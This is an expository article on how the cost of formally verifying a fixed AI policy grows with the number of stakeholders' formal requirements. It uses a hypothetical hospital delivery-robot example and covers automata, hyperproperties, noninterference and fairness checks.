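# The cost of verifying one AI policy against many parties' formal requirements

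## What is checked, and what the cost consists of

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written requirement in every situation that a model of the system allows, not only those that testers tried. Engineers have applied it to computer chips, operating systems and aircraft controllers for decades. A newer use is verifying AI systems that act in shared places such as hospitals and warehouses, where several parties with a stake in what the system does can each write a requirement, and the same system has to meet them all. The amount of work needed to prove that it does depends on how many parties there are and what kinds of requirements they write.

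The AI system is represented as a policy, a fixed rule for choosing its action in each situation. A party's requirement becomes a constraint once it is written in a formal language that a program can check. The conjunction of the constraints is the single requirement that all of them hold. No constraint is relaxed to satisfy another, so each party in effect has a veto over the policy.

The framework that fits this task most directly is "guaranteed safe AI". Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave this name, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, to a family of proposals for AI systems with a quantitative guarantee. The framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier, which is a program or procedure, either proves that the policy meets the specification,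 relative to the world model, or finds a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a set of specifications in place of one. In one of their examples, the specification for a self-driving car is a "rulebook" of rules ranked by priority, which is less strict than requiring every rule to hold.

Dalrymple later launched a programme along these lines at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The agency has since stopped the part that would have trained specialised AI models because, according to an interview published by ARIA (2025), general models would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moves the £18 million saved into tools for AI-assisted modelling and proof, and makes cybersecurity the first application. The programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives the total budget as £59 million and announces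 that a planned funding round for cyber-physical systems, which include hospital robots, will not go ahead. Work on the programme ends in 2027. Its open problems still include how to turn the preferences of several stakeholders into specifications.

### One hospital, five parties

In a hypothetical hospital, one policy steers all the delivery robots. The world model covers the floor plan, the doors, the people walking around and the incoming requests. Together, the policy and the model can reach 10,000 situations. Five parties have each written a constraint.

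| Party | Constraint | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Fire officer | Always: no exit is blocked | One run that reaches a state with a blocked exit |
| Staff | Always: no robot is in an occupied room | One run that reaches a state with a robot in an occupied room |
| Patients | From every urgent request: delivery within ten steps, with probability at least 0.99 | A set of runs that miss the deadline and have a combined probability above 0.01 |
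| Privacy officer | Visible behaviour does not depend on a patient's identity | Two runs that match in everything except the patient's identity, with different visible behaviour |
| Insurer | Always: if the floor is wet, speed is within the limit | One run that reaches a state with a wet floor and a robot above the limit |

The case is invented but plausible. *QANAD* (Ye, Yan and Gerasimou, 2024) modelled a hospital in which robots must bring urgent medicine to a room within ten minutes with a probability of 99.9%. No single robot could meet that requirement on either of the two available routes, so the plan sends two robots with the same medicine by different routes. All but the smallest of the test models in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) have between 6,880 and 16,496 states. A model of a real hospital would have vastly more.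 Two robots on a map of 100 squares already have 10,000 combinations of positions, without counting doors or patients.

### States, runs and proofs

A state is a complete snapshot of the system: where each robot is and how fast it is moving, which rooms have people in them, which floors are wet, and which requests are open. A run is a sequence of states that begins at the starting state, with each later state being one that can follow from the state before it. A state is reachable if at least one run visits it, and the state space is the set of all reachable states.

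Constraints on runs use a few time words. "Always" means in every state of the run, "eventually" means in at least one, and "within ten steps" means no later than the tenth step from now. "Until" connects two conditions, as in Gross's example of a robot that must, with a probability of at least 0.99, avoid collisions until it reaches its goal. This requirement excludes both a robot that crashes and one that stays safe by never arriving.

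When a constraint fails, most verifiers can return a counterexample, which is a run or a set of runs that violates it. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*. A home-care robot must call for help within four minutes of detecting a person on the floor. In the run that the verifier found, the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal when it detects the person. It takes three minutes to drop the errand and two more to call, so the call comes after five minutes. The engineers know from this run what to repair.

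Three of the hospital's constraints are trace properties, which a verifier can check one run at a time. The patients' constraint concerns the probability of a condition of the same kind. The privacy officer's constraint is a hyperproperty, which a verifier can check only by comparing several runs.

A verifier can prove that something *always* holds in two ways. It can check every reachable state, or it can use an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves, so it is true in every reachable state. A constraint can hold in every reachable state without being inductive. Suppose a robot at full speed needs one more square to slow down. When such a robot is on the square next to an exit, "no exit is blocked" holds, but one step later it doesn't. A policy that always brakes two squares early never reaches this situation, but the constraint alone doesn't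 rule it out. Much of the ingenuity in a proof goes into finding the stronger condition it needs, which here is that no exit is blocked *and* no robot is at full speed on a square next to one.

Fixing the policy simplifies the problem a great deal. Without a policy, a world model is a decision problem, in which one policy must be chosen from all the conceivable ones. If the robots have four possible actions in each of 10,000 states, there are 4 to the power of 10,000 policies to choose from. With the policy fixed, each state has exactly one action, and only the response of the surroundings remains open. If the world model lists the possible responses without probabilities, the result is a plain transition system, a graph of states with arrows between them. If it gives each response a probability, the result is a Markov chain. A model can also do both, for instance by giving a probability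 for a door being shut and none for what people do. The verifier then takes the worst case over whatever has no probability. All this assumes that the policy's choice depends only on the current state. If the policy has a memory, the contents of the memory become part of the state, which enlarges the state space.

On a Markov chain the patients' constraint comes down to arithmetic. Write *p*ₖ(*s*) for the probability that the delivery happens within *k* steps from state *s*. If *s* is a state in which the robot has already delivered, this is 1 for every *k*. For any other state *p*₀(*s*) is 0, and

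*p*ₖ₊₁(*s*) = Σ P(*s*, *s*′) · *p*ₖ(*s*′),

where P(*s*, *s*′) is the probability of moving from *s* to *s*′ in one step and the sum runs over all possible next states. Ten rounds of this give *p*₁₀ for every state at once, and the verifier reads off the states in which an urgent request has just come in. With about three possible next states each, 10,000 states need some 300,000 multiplications. A laptop does that in a fraction of a second.

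### Where the cost arises

For a model of this size the arithmetic takes very little computation, so most of the work must lie elsewhere. The first part is writing the constraints. If the patients' 0.99 were an average over all requests, a policy could fail every delivery to one distant ward, so long as that ward sent fewer than one request in a hundred. The version in the table forbids this, but someone had to notice the difference. The staff's constraint has a similar problem. If a nurse walks into an empty room where a robot is waiting, the policy is in violation although the robot never moved. The staff may have meant only that no robot may *enter* an occupied room. Calinescu and colleagues describe a process in which lawyers, ethicists, regulators and users settle such points. In their care robot example, a drafting error led to more engineering work. One rule forbade the robot to call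 emergency services for a fallen person who had not assented, but an unconscious person cannot assent. The repair needed a new exception in the rule and a new ability in the robot to detect whether somebody responds. Each new party brings at least one round of this work.

The parties can share a world model, but it takes a lot of work to build. Ye and colleagues point out that building one and writing properties for it requires knowledge of probabilistic models, verification and the particular tool, which few engineers have. Their hospital model has 20 input parameters for a single delivery. The difficulty may be one of principle in open-ended environments, where Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, considers methods that need explicit, finite models and exhaustive exploration impractical. Engineers can have a model learned from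 data instead, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, trace how errors in a learned model can lead to unsafe decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much model errors weaken a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a result proved over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ten steps and ε = 0.001, that is about 0.990, so model error alone could use up the whole one-percent allowance in the patients' constraint.

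Machine time and memory grow with the number of states and arrows. Checking an AI policy takes additional time because the verifier has to query the policy for its action in every reachable state. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) reports such checks for small open language models on one computer. A stock-trading task with 691 reachable states took 678 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. A small network trained by trial and error on the same task reached only 130 states, and the whole check took less than a second. The slowest model, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, needed over four hours for 17 states. The hospital's 10,000 states would take just under three hours at the stock-trading language model's rate and more than three months at the reasoning model's. Faster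 models will reduce these times. The policy's answers do not depend on whose constraint is being checked, so a verifier that stores them has to query the policy only once per state for all five parties.

Verification requires human proof effort when the state space is infinite or too large to explore fully. Someone then has to find an inductive invariant, or divide the system into parts and give each a contract, which states what the part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees when that assumption holds. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that verifying even simple properties of software took highly specialised labour, and they expected AI to take over much of it. Two years later, Ammann relies on the same expectation, noting that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size in the past.

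Checking a finished proof takes far less work than finding one. The verifier can record its proof as a certificate that a small independent program can check. Dalrymple and colleagues put the length of such a program at a few hundred lines. This helps when there are many parties, because the fire officer needn't trust the insurer's consultants. But as Ammann points out, a party who did not run the verification still needs some reason to believe that the proof is about the system actually in use.

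The last part of the cost is repeating the verification after a change. Gross had language models write the weights of small neural networks that drive a simulated taxi. The taxi had to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel. In one run, the first network met this requirement with probability 1. The language model then edited the weights to bring the network's choices closer to a list of optimal actions. The share of states with an optimal choice rose from 37.9% to 98.4%, but a fresh check showed that the probability of meeting the requirement had fallen to 0. One more round of verification and repair restored it. In the hospital, any change to the policy puts all five results in doubt, whereas a change to the insurer's speed limit affects only the insurer's result, provided the policy still passes.

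The taxi experiments also show what can happen when a party joins late. Six networks had been written for the two jobs alone, without a fuel reserve requirement. When that requirement was added, checks showed that four networks already met it and the other two were certain to fail it. The four needed no work beyond that one check each. Each of the other two would have to be replaced with a new policy, and everything that held for the old policy would have to be proved again for the new one.

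### What researchers have measured

No published study seems to have measured how the cost of verifying an AI policy grows with the number of human stakeholders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts settings with several stakeholders under one research area and formal verification under another, and apparently neither area covers the combination. Calinescu and colleagues, whose work is closest in subject, report no costs by number of stakeholders.

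Some studies vary a quantity related to the number of parties. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports 52 minutes of verification for a team of five artificial agents and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven, but the added agents are actors to verify rather than parties with requirements. *PASTA* (2026) uses a language model to compare AI systems with five laws at once in under two minutes, but it does not produce a proof. The nearest match is *An automatic tool for checking multi-party contracts* (2018), which checks contracts in the everyday sense of agreements. With ten possible actions and five or six individuals, every check finished. With eleven individuals, 16 checks did not finish, and with twelve, 20 did not, while memory use rose from about one gigabyte to three. This suggests that the number of parties can matter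 by itself, although the tool checks the text of agreements rather than a policy.

The evidence on cost therefore has to come from other systems, chiefly hardware, operating systems and cloud security, where people have spent years proving many requirements about one object and recording the effort. The evidence about search carries over well, because once the policy is fixed, the verifier searches through states and transitions in the same way whether a circuit or a neural network produced them. Records of human labour are a weaker guide, because a chip comes with an exact description of its behaviour, which a setting such as a hospital corridor lacks.

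## When the task splits into one check per party

Part of the cost question can be answered by logic, without measurements. Once the policy is fixed, a verifier can check each party's constraint separately, and the policy meets all the constraints exactly when every check succeeds.

The proof takes a few lines. Let *R* be the set of runs that the policy and the world model allow, and let φ₁, …, φₙ be the parties' constraints, all of them trace properties for now. The conjunction φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ holds for the system if every run in *R* satisfies it. A single run satisfies a conjunction exactly when it satisfies each part, which is how Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis*, define "and" for runs. So these statements are equivalent:

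- Every run in *R* satisfies φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ.
- For every run in *R* and every *i*, the run satisfies φᵢ.
- For every *i*, every run in *R* satisfies φᵢ.

The last step swaps the order of the two "everys", and the last line lists the separate checks. In the hospital, the patients' and privacy officer's constraints are about *R* as a whole rather than single runs. But each is still either true or false of the fixed system, so checking them separately still determines whether they all hold. The proof doesn't depend on how the policy picks its actions, so it applies to neural networks as well as circuits.

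Hardware engineers rely on the same fact because they sometimes write hundreds or thousands of properties for one design. *Efficient Verification of Multi-Property Designs (The Benefit of Wrong Assumptions)* (Goldberg, Güdemann and colleagues, 2017) proves it by considering the first state in which a run breaks the conjunction. That state must break at least one property, so a counterexample to the conjunction is always a counterexample to at least one party's constraint.

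If *C* stands for the least work that suffices to verify something, then

*C*(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ) ≤ *C*(φ₁) + … + *C*(φₙ).

A twenty-first party therefore adds at most one more check. The checks don't depend on one another's results, so with one computer per party they take only as long as the slowest check. They must all use the same policy and world model. If the insurer's consultants work from last year's floor plan, their *R* is a different set and the proof no longer applies.

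### Adding and multiplying monitors

Joint checking can take about as much computation as separate checking or vastly more, depending on how the verifier represents the constraints. Many verifiers turn a constraint into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads a run step by step and accepts or rejects it. A deterministic automaton has exactly one next state for each event, so it can serve as a monitor running alongside the system. A nondeterministic automaton may have several next states, and it accepts a run if at least one sequence of choices ends in acceptance. To look for violations, the verifier runs the system and the automaton together and searches the pairs of states they can reach.

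Suppose 20 wards receive laundry in sets of five parcels. Each ward requires that the number of parcels it has received by the end of the shift be a multiple of five. A monitor for one ward needs five states, one for each possible remainder.

To refute the conjunction, the verifier only has to find one ward with an incomplete set. It can combine the 20 monitors, each set to accept runs that end with the wrong remainder, by adding a new start state that leads into any one of them. The resulting nondeterministic automaton has 20 × 5 + 1 = 101 states. *A Survey on Operational State Complexity* (Gao, Moreira and colleagues, 2015) gives the general figure for two automata with *m* and *n* states as *m* + *n* + 1. On a system with 10,000 states, the search covers at most 1,010,000 pairs. Twenty separate searches of 50,000 pairs each come to 1,000,000, which is practically the same work.

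A single deterministic monitor for all the wards has to store all 20 remainders at once, because any of them could still be wrong at the end. It needs 5²⁰ states, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. At one byte per state, that is 95 terabytes, not counting the hospital's own states. Gao and colleagues report that for any number of deterministic automata, the worst-case size of the combined automaton is exactly the product of their sizes. Restricting the parties to "always" constraints doesn't help in general. Under these constraints, every beginning of an acceptable run is itself acceptable, and *Operations on Automata with All States Final* (2014) establishes that the sizes of two automata can still multiply in that case.

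Multiplying the monitors' sizes gives only an upper bound, though, and real sets of constraints may stay far below it. Gao and colleagues note that two monitors can combine into a minimal monitor of any size from 1 up to the full product. They also note that a fixed set of events allows only a limited number of different five-state monitors. If 20 parties react to the same few events, some of their monitors may be identical, and a duplicate adds no states to the combined monitor. The laundry example reaches the full product because each ward counts its own parcels.

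Some questions require tracking all the constraints at once, such as whether any single run satisfies them all. Separate checks can't answer this because each constraint may hold on a different run. *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness* (Wehar, 2025) describes the standard method, a search through the product, whose running time has the number of automata in the exponent. Kozen proved in 1977 that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. Nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. *Intersecting Dense Automata* (Chistikov and Rino, 2026) gives a way to avoid many of the product's transitions, but in the worst case all its states are still needed. A verifier with a fixed policy doesn't need to answer this question. If it builds the deterministic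 product anyway, it may do an enormous amount of work for an answer that 20 small searches would have given.

### When the policy is still to be chosen

Splitting fails if the task is to find a policy rather than to check one. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives a small example with two goals and three possible actions. The first action reaches goal one with probability 0.6 and never reaches goal two. The second reaches goal two with probability 0.8 and never reaches goal one. The third reaches each goal with probability 0.5. If one party demands at least 0.6 for goal one and another demands at least 0.8 for goal two, a separate search for each party succeeds, but no policy satisfies both. Choosing among the actions at random makes some compromises possible, such as 0.55 for goal one and 0.25 for goal two, but not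 others, such as 0.55 for goal one and 0.5 for goal two.

The logical reason is that "there is a policy such that" does not distribute over "and". It does distribute over "or", and *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) uses this to treat alternatives one at a time. If somebody proposes the third action as a fixed policy, two separate checks are enough again, and each returns 0.5.

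A construction in *Generalised Reachability Games* (Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much harder it is to choose a policy than to check one. A robot moves along a corridor with 50 forks in a row. It can go left or right at each fork, and the two branches meet again before the next. Each party names three branches and is satisfied if the robot takes at least one of them. Any one party is easy to satisfy, and walking a given route once is enough to check whether it satisfies everybody. But finding a route that satisfies everybody means searching among 2⁵⁰ routes, and no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. The forks act as the variables of a logical formula and the parties as its clauses, so this is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

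Bose and colleagues show that the difficulty of checking whether the system reaches every target depends on who has choices left. The check takes polynomial time if only the surroundings do, as with a fixed policy. This works because the system is sure to reach all the targets from exactly those states where it is sure to reach each one separately, as *The surprizing complexity of generalized reachability games* (2010) explains. The problem is NP-complete if only the system has choices and PSPACE-complete if both do. It becomes easy again if each party names one place instead of several alternatives.

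The policy's memory can also grow with the number of parties. Bose and colleagues prove that a policy that must reach *k* targets may need 2*ᵏ* − 1 different memory contents, or 1,048,575 for 20 targets, essentially to track which targets it has visited. Since a fixed policy's memory counts as part of the state, every party's check then runs on a much larger state space. The splitting theorem still holds, but each term in the sum grows with the number of parties.

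Separate searches are still useful as a first filter. If no policy can satisfy one party's constraint, none can satisfy everyone's, so the tool Li and colleagues built stops as soon as it finds such a constraint. If each constraint can be satisfied on its own, the tool still has to combine the results.

*Specification Decomposition for Reactive Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Geier and Passing, 2021) gives a precise condition under which choosing a policy does split into separate tasks. The constraints may refer to the same inputs, but each must concern its own outputs, and together they must amount to the whole requirement. A party that cares only about door locks and one that cares only about room lighting would meet this condition. Finkbeiner and colleagues found 39 specifications in standard benchmarks that can be split this way. On a buffer with three receivers, one tool finished in 28 seconds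 with the split and had not finished after an hour without it. The hospital's parties would gain little from this, since most of them make demands on the same robots' movements.

### Requirements that tie the parties together

Even with a fixed policy, the parties can agree on a requirement that isn't a plain conjunction, such as a minimum probability that all their constraints hold at once. Suppose two constraints each hold with probability 0.99. If they fail on the same runs, both hold with probability 0.99, but if they never fail on the same run, that probability is 0.98. Separate checks can establish that each constraint's probability is high enough, but not the probability that both hold at once. Randour and colleagues treat the two questions as different problems.

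A majority rule doesn't split into one check per party either. Suppose that on every run a closed corridor cuts off one of three wards, which could be any of them, and the robot visits the other two. "The robot visits this ward" fails as a requirement for each ward, yet "the robot visits at least two wards" holds on every run. According to Bose and colleagues, checking this type of requirement is easy if each party names a single place, but coNP-complete if parties may accept either of two places, so a violation is easy to confirm but may be very hard to find or rule out.

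Probably a more common problem is that one party's constraint refers to another's. The staff might require that no robot be in an occupied room unless the patient there has consented, and let the patients define consent. Once the patients have defined it, the staff's constraint is an ordinary statement about runs and can be checked separately like any other. But if the patients later decide that a nod no longer counts as consent, the staff need a new check even though they haven't changed their constraint.

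An unwritten exception can make the separate checks misleading. The fire officer might add that a robot must leave an exit area within two steps of an alarm, which may take more speed than the insurer allows on a wet floor. As written, the two constraints conflict whenever an alarm sounds while a robot is on a wet floor near an exit. The policy then fails one of the checks, even if every party assumed that the fire rule would take precedence. Adding "unless an alarm is sounding" to the insurer's constraint fixes this, and the task splits again. Someone has to notice the missing exception first, as with access policies in cloud computing, where one document can forbid what another permits. Five parties make 10 pairs to compare and 20 make 190, so the work of comparing requirements may well grow faster than the number of checks.

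A general priority rule can be harder to write out. Suppose the insurer's limit may be violated only when no available action would have satisfied both parties. The verifier then has to examine actions the policy did not take, and the set *R* contains no information about them.

### Expensive constraints and shared work

A constraint that can be checked separately can still take a lot of computation to check. Linear temporal logic, the usual language for "always", "eventually" and "until", is compact, but its formulas can translate into much larger automata. Finkbeiner and colleagues note that translation into a nondeterministic automaton can cause exponential growth, and Li and colleagues give a doubly exponential worst case for deterministic automata. Ignoring constants, a formula of length 10 could produce a nondeterministic automaton with about a thousand states, or a deterministic one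 whose number of states has 309 digits.

Constraints about probabilities are especially prone to this, because an ordinary nondeterministic automaton may accept the same run in several ways and so count it more than once. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) uses automata that accept each run in at most one way. For Markov chains, this reduces the worst-case memory from doubly to singly exponential when finding a part of the model that demonstrates the result. A party that writes a complicated formula for such a constraint slows only its own check, so the obvious remedy is to simplify that formula.

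The theorem also leaves open whether sharing work would take less time than the separate checks combined. Sometimes it clearly would. If the hospital's policy is as slow as the stock-trading language model, waiting for its answers takes nearly fourteen hours when each of five checks queries it separately, but under three when the checks share the answers.

Proofs can overlap too. The fire officer's constraint is not inductive on its own. Suppose a sixth party, the maintenance department, requires the missing half, that no robot is ever at full speed on a square next to an exit. Checking the constraints jointly then leaves little to find, while checking the fire officer's constraint separately requires finding that condition. Goldberg and colleagues explain why the stronger requirement can be easier to prove. A weaker requirement rules out fewer bad states, but its proof must cover runs that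 pass through states the stronger one already excludes. Their method checks each constraint separately while assuming the others.

Combining constraints can also make verification harder. The verifier must rule out more bad states than it would for any single constraint, while checking constraints separately lets it fit each proof to one constraint.

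## Requirements that compare several runs

Splitting the task gives each party a separate check, but some checks can be far larger than others. The insurer's constraint requires a search of at most 10,000 states. The privacy officer's constraint is about pairs of runs, so the verifier may have to search as many as 100 million pairs of states. In the worst case, this one party adds as much work as 10,000 parties with "always" constraints.

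*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave constraints of this kind their name. It treats a system as a set of runs. A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all the system's runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, so whether a run is acceptable can depend on which other runs the system has. One of the paper's examples is a limit on the average response time over all runs, under which a slow run can be acceptable if enough others are fast.

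The privacy officer's constraint is a version of noninterference. In its original form, this requires that commands from users with a high security clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance observe. In the hospital, the secret is the patient's identity and the observer is anyone who can see the robots. Suppose a robot takes the service lift for one well-known patient and the main corridor for everybody else. Neither route is wrong in itself, but someone who knows the habit can tell who the medicine is for. As a formula, the constraint is

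∀π ∀π′: always (same surroundings) → always (same visible behaviour).

The symbols ∀π ∀π′ mean "for every two runs π and π′". "Same surroundings" means that the doors, people and requests are the same in both runs, except for the patient's identity.

### Running two copies side by side

Self-composition turns this constraint into one that a verifier can check on single runs:

1. Make a second copy of the system and rename its variables, so that a robot's position *x* becomes *x*′ in the copy.
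2. Start the two copies in states that match in everything except the patient's identity.
3. Let both copies take each step together, with the same doors, people and requests.
4. Check that the visible behaviour of the two copies is always the same.

The last step is an ordinary trace property of the combined system, whose states are pairs of hospital states. If it fails, the verifier returns one run of the combined system, which contains the two hospital runs that expose the patient. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the method works with *k* copies if every violation shows up in the finite beginnings of at most *k* runs. They call such constraints *k*-safety.

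Some constraints need more than two copies. The privacy officer might allow the robots to reveal one bit of information, such as whether the patient is in isolation. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) shows that, for a common measure of leakage, checking a limit of *q* bits requires comparing 2^*q* + 1 runs. An observer can tell 2^*q* cases apart with *q* bits, so a violation consists of 2^*q* + 1 distinguishable runs.

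| Permitted leak | Runs to compare | Combined states, at most | Memory at one byte per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10⁸ | 100 megabytes |
| One bit | 3 | 10¹² | 1 terabyte |
| Two bits | 5 | 10²⁰ | 100 million terabytes |

The number of reachable pairs may be much lower. If the policy ignores the patient's identity, the two copies are always in states that differ only in that identity. With ten possible patients, each state can be paired with at most nine others, which makes at most 90,000 pairs instead of 100 million. The number grows if the policy uses the identity in ways an observer can't see, for instance to plan which drawer to unlock, because the hidden parts of the two states can then differ in many combinations.

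Waiting for the policy's answers takes no longer with more copies, because all of them can use the same stored answers.

### When a constraint asks for another run to exist

The usual language for hyperproperties is HyperLTL, which *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduced. It puts "for all runs" and "there exists a run" in front of a linear temporal logic formula. The privacy officer's formula uses only "for all". According to Finkbeiner's survey *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025), checking a fixed formula like this requires only nondeterministic logarithmic space in the size of the system, as does searching for a path in a graph. The running time is therefore polynomial in the number of states, but the exponent can grow with the number of runs compared.

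The "for all" version can be too strict. Suppose the dispatch software sometimes has two free robots, and the world model leaves the choice between them open. Two runs may then look different for reasons unrelated to the patient, and the check fails. The privacy officer could instead accept generalised noninterference, which requires that for any two runs there exists a third with the patient of the first and the visible behaviour of the second. Whatever an observer sees is then compatible with every patient.

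No number of copies is enough for this version because, as *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) points out, it mixes "for all" with "there exists" and so is not *k*-safety for any *k*. Finding two runs without a matching third does not prove a violation, since the third may exist elsewhere in the system. To prove one, the verifier has to rule out a matching run across the whole system.

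Each switch between "for all" and "there exists" is an alternation. According to Finkbeiner, checking a requirement with one alternation is PSPACE-complete in the size of the system, and each further alternation adds another exponential. If the model has no cycles, for instance because every state records the time and the shift ends, the problem with one alternation drops to NP or coNP. But recording the time also multiplies the number of states.

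The extra computation comes from having to prove that something does not exist. For the simpler pattern, "for every run there exists a partner run", the verifier has to show that no run of the system lacks a partner. It builds an automaton that reads a run and guesses a partner step by step. A run lacks a partner only if *every* possible guess fails, so the verifier has to track all the guesses that are still open, which means a set of states instead of a single state. Ten thousand states have 2^10,000 subsets, a number with 3,011 digits. A second alternation can require tracking sets of such sets.

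Measured verification times are often far below this. In *AutoHyper*, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023) tested random formulas with one to four alternations and found that each additional alternation took only slightly longer to process than the one before, although the theory allows exponential growth. However, their systems were small, and times varied widely between them. Verifying generalised noninterference took 1.46 seconds for a program with 291 states, but for another with 225 states, only one of four methods finished within a minute, taking 45 seconds.

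Three years later, *OmegaHyper* (Pacheco, 2026) tested a successor to this tool on 120 published benchmarks, nearly all with at most one alternation. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per run on a laptop, the new tool left seven undecided. One constraint of the form "for any two runs there exists a third" took 84 seconds on a combined system of about 10¹⁴ states, more than the 10¹² for three copies of the hospital. A larger instance, with about 10²⁶ states, failed before the check began. Size alone is a poor predictor of running time, since another constraint with one alternation took 797 seconds on about 10¹¹ states.

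Alternation also makes a proof easier to invalidate, because removing runs from the system can remove one that the proof needs to exist. A proof of a constraint that uses only "for all" still holds after any such removal. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, with the choice left open. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so they reveal nothing about it. A version that always outputs the secret bit has only some of the original's runs, but it reveals the secret. In the hospital, engineers who settle the open dispatch choice might likewise remove the runs that kept patients indistinguishable.

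### Ways to avoid the full combination

The order in which the copies run affects the proof. If the second copy starts only when the first has finished, the verifier has to keep track of everything visible in the first run until it can compare the two. If the copies run side by side, it can compare them at every step. A product program also merges the steps that both copies take in the same way. The inductive invariant can then be as simple as "the copies agree on everything except the patient's identity", however complicated the route planning is. There are still few machine-checked proofs in this area, according to *Formalization of security* (2026), although the operating-system kernel seL4 has one for confidentiality.

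Constructing combined states only when the search reaches them also reduces the work. In *TAPAAL HyperLTL*, Gonzalez, Jensen and colleagues (2025) compared this with building the full self-composition in advance. They used 3,900 formulas about 260 real computer networks, each stating that two, three or four routes exist that don't overload any link. With two routes, the methods performed about equally. With four, the method that built the full self-composition failed to finish within 15 minutes on more than half of the formulas solved by the method that built states as needed. Similarly, when Pacheco's tool combined the copies in advance, it ran out of memory on the largest instances in one family that it could otherwise solve.

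Verifiers that work on circuits don't have to list states. Two copies of a circuit have twice as many components, even though the number of possible states is squared. Beutner and Finkbeiner report that one such tool, MCHyper, can check constraints without alternation on circuits with thousands of latches, which store one bit each. A thousand latches allow 2^1,000 states. A neural network on a chip is also a circuit, but a very large one, so this result probably helps more with the world model than with the policy.

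A person can sometimes remove an alternation by supplying a rule for choosing a run. In the dispatch example, the rule is that the third run copies the dispatch choices of the second. The verifier then only has to check that the rule always works, which is a "for all" constraint. Programs can also search for such rules, but they may miss one when the right choice depends on what happens later. In random tests by Beutner and Finkbeiner, the constraint held in 61.1% of cases, and an automatic search for a rule proved it in 60.4%.

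Some constraints limit how many runs can be related in a given way. Translating a limit of *n* into HyperLTL takes a number of copies that grows with *n*. *Model Checking Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2019) gives an algorithm that avoids the copies and whose complexity doesn't depend on *n*.

### Fairness between groups and between individuals

Suppose a patients' association joins the hospital's parties and demands that the robots treat speakers of different languages fairly. This could mean equal outcome rates, where the share of urgent deliveries that arrive on time differs by at most one percentage point between any two languages. The verifier can compute the rate for one group at a time, using the same arithmetic as for the patients' constraint and an estimate of how often each kind of request comes in. It then compares only the highest and lowest rates, because no other pair can differ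 by more. For *n* groups, the verifier computes *n* rates and doesn't need to copy the system.

Equal rates can hide unequal treatment. If the robots are late for Polish speakers every morning and for Turkish speakers every afternoon, the rates may match, but many patients would have had their medicine on time if they had spoken the other language. Individual fairness rules this out by requiring that two people who differ only in a protected attribute receive the same treatment. For a classifier *f*, a program that assigns each input to a category, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, write it as

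∀*x* ∀*s*₁, *s*₂: *f*(*x*, *s*₁) = *f*(*x*, *s*₂),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are values of the protected attributes and *x* is everything else. This is noninterference with the language in place of the secret, so the verifier has to compare two runs.

Among *n* groups there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four languages, five age bands and two sexes make 40 groups and 780 pairs. One formula covers them all because *s*₁ and *s*₂ range over every value. A 41st group would add a value to the search but not another formula. A verifier that can only handle two fixed groups at a time needs only 39 checks, one for each other group against a single reference group, because groups that are treated the same as the reference group are treated the same as each other. This shortcut fails if the constraint allows small differences, because two groups can each be within the tolerance of a third but not of each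 other. Separate formulas are necessary when the parties disagree about which differences matter, for instance if one lets the robots give priority to older patients.

Experiments on individual fairness mostly use small neural networks that make a single decision, such as predicting someone's income or credit risk. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) apply self-composition directly in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*. Their "dual network" contains two copies of the original, which share the ordinary attributes but have separate protected ones, and it outputs 1 if the two decisions differ. This only doubles the number of neurons, but it squares the maximum number of activation patterns. Each neuron of the common ReLU type is either on or off, so a network with 50 of them has up to 2⁵⁰ patterns (about 10¹⁵), and its dual network has up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰). Huang and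 colleagues find unfair pairs that earlier tests missed, but the number of patterns and the time to solve each one still limit complete verification.

An older tool, Fairify, encodes the network's computations exactly and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. Zhang and Sun report that of 25 classifiers checked this way, 19 were unfair and 6 remained undecided. In the tests reported in *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024), Fairify could certify only networks with up to about 100 neurons.

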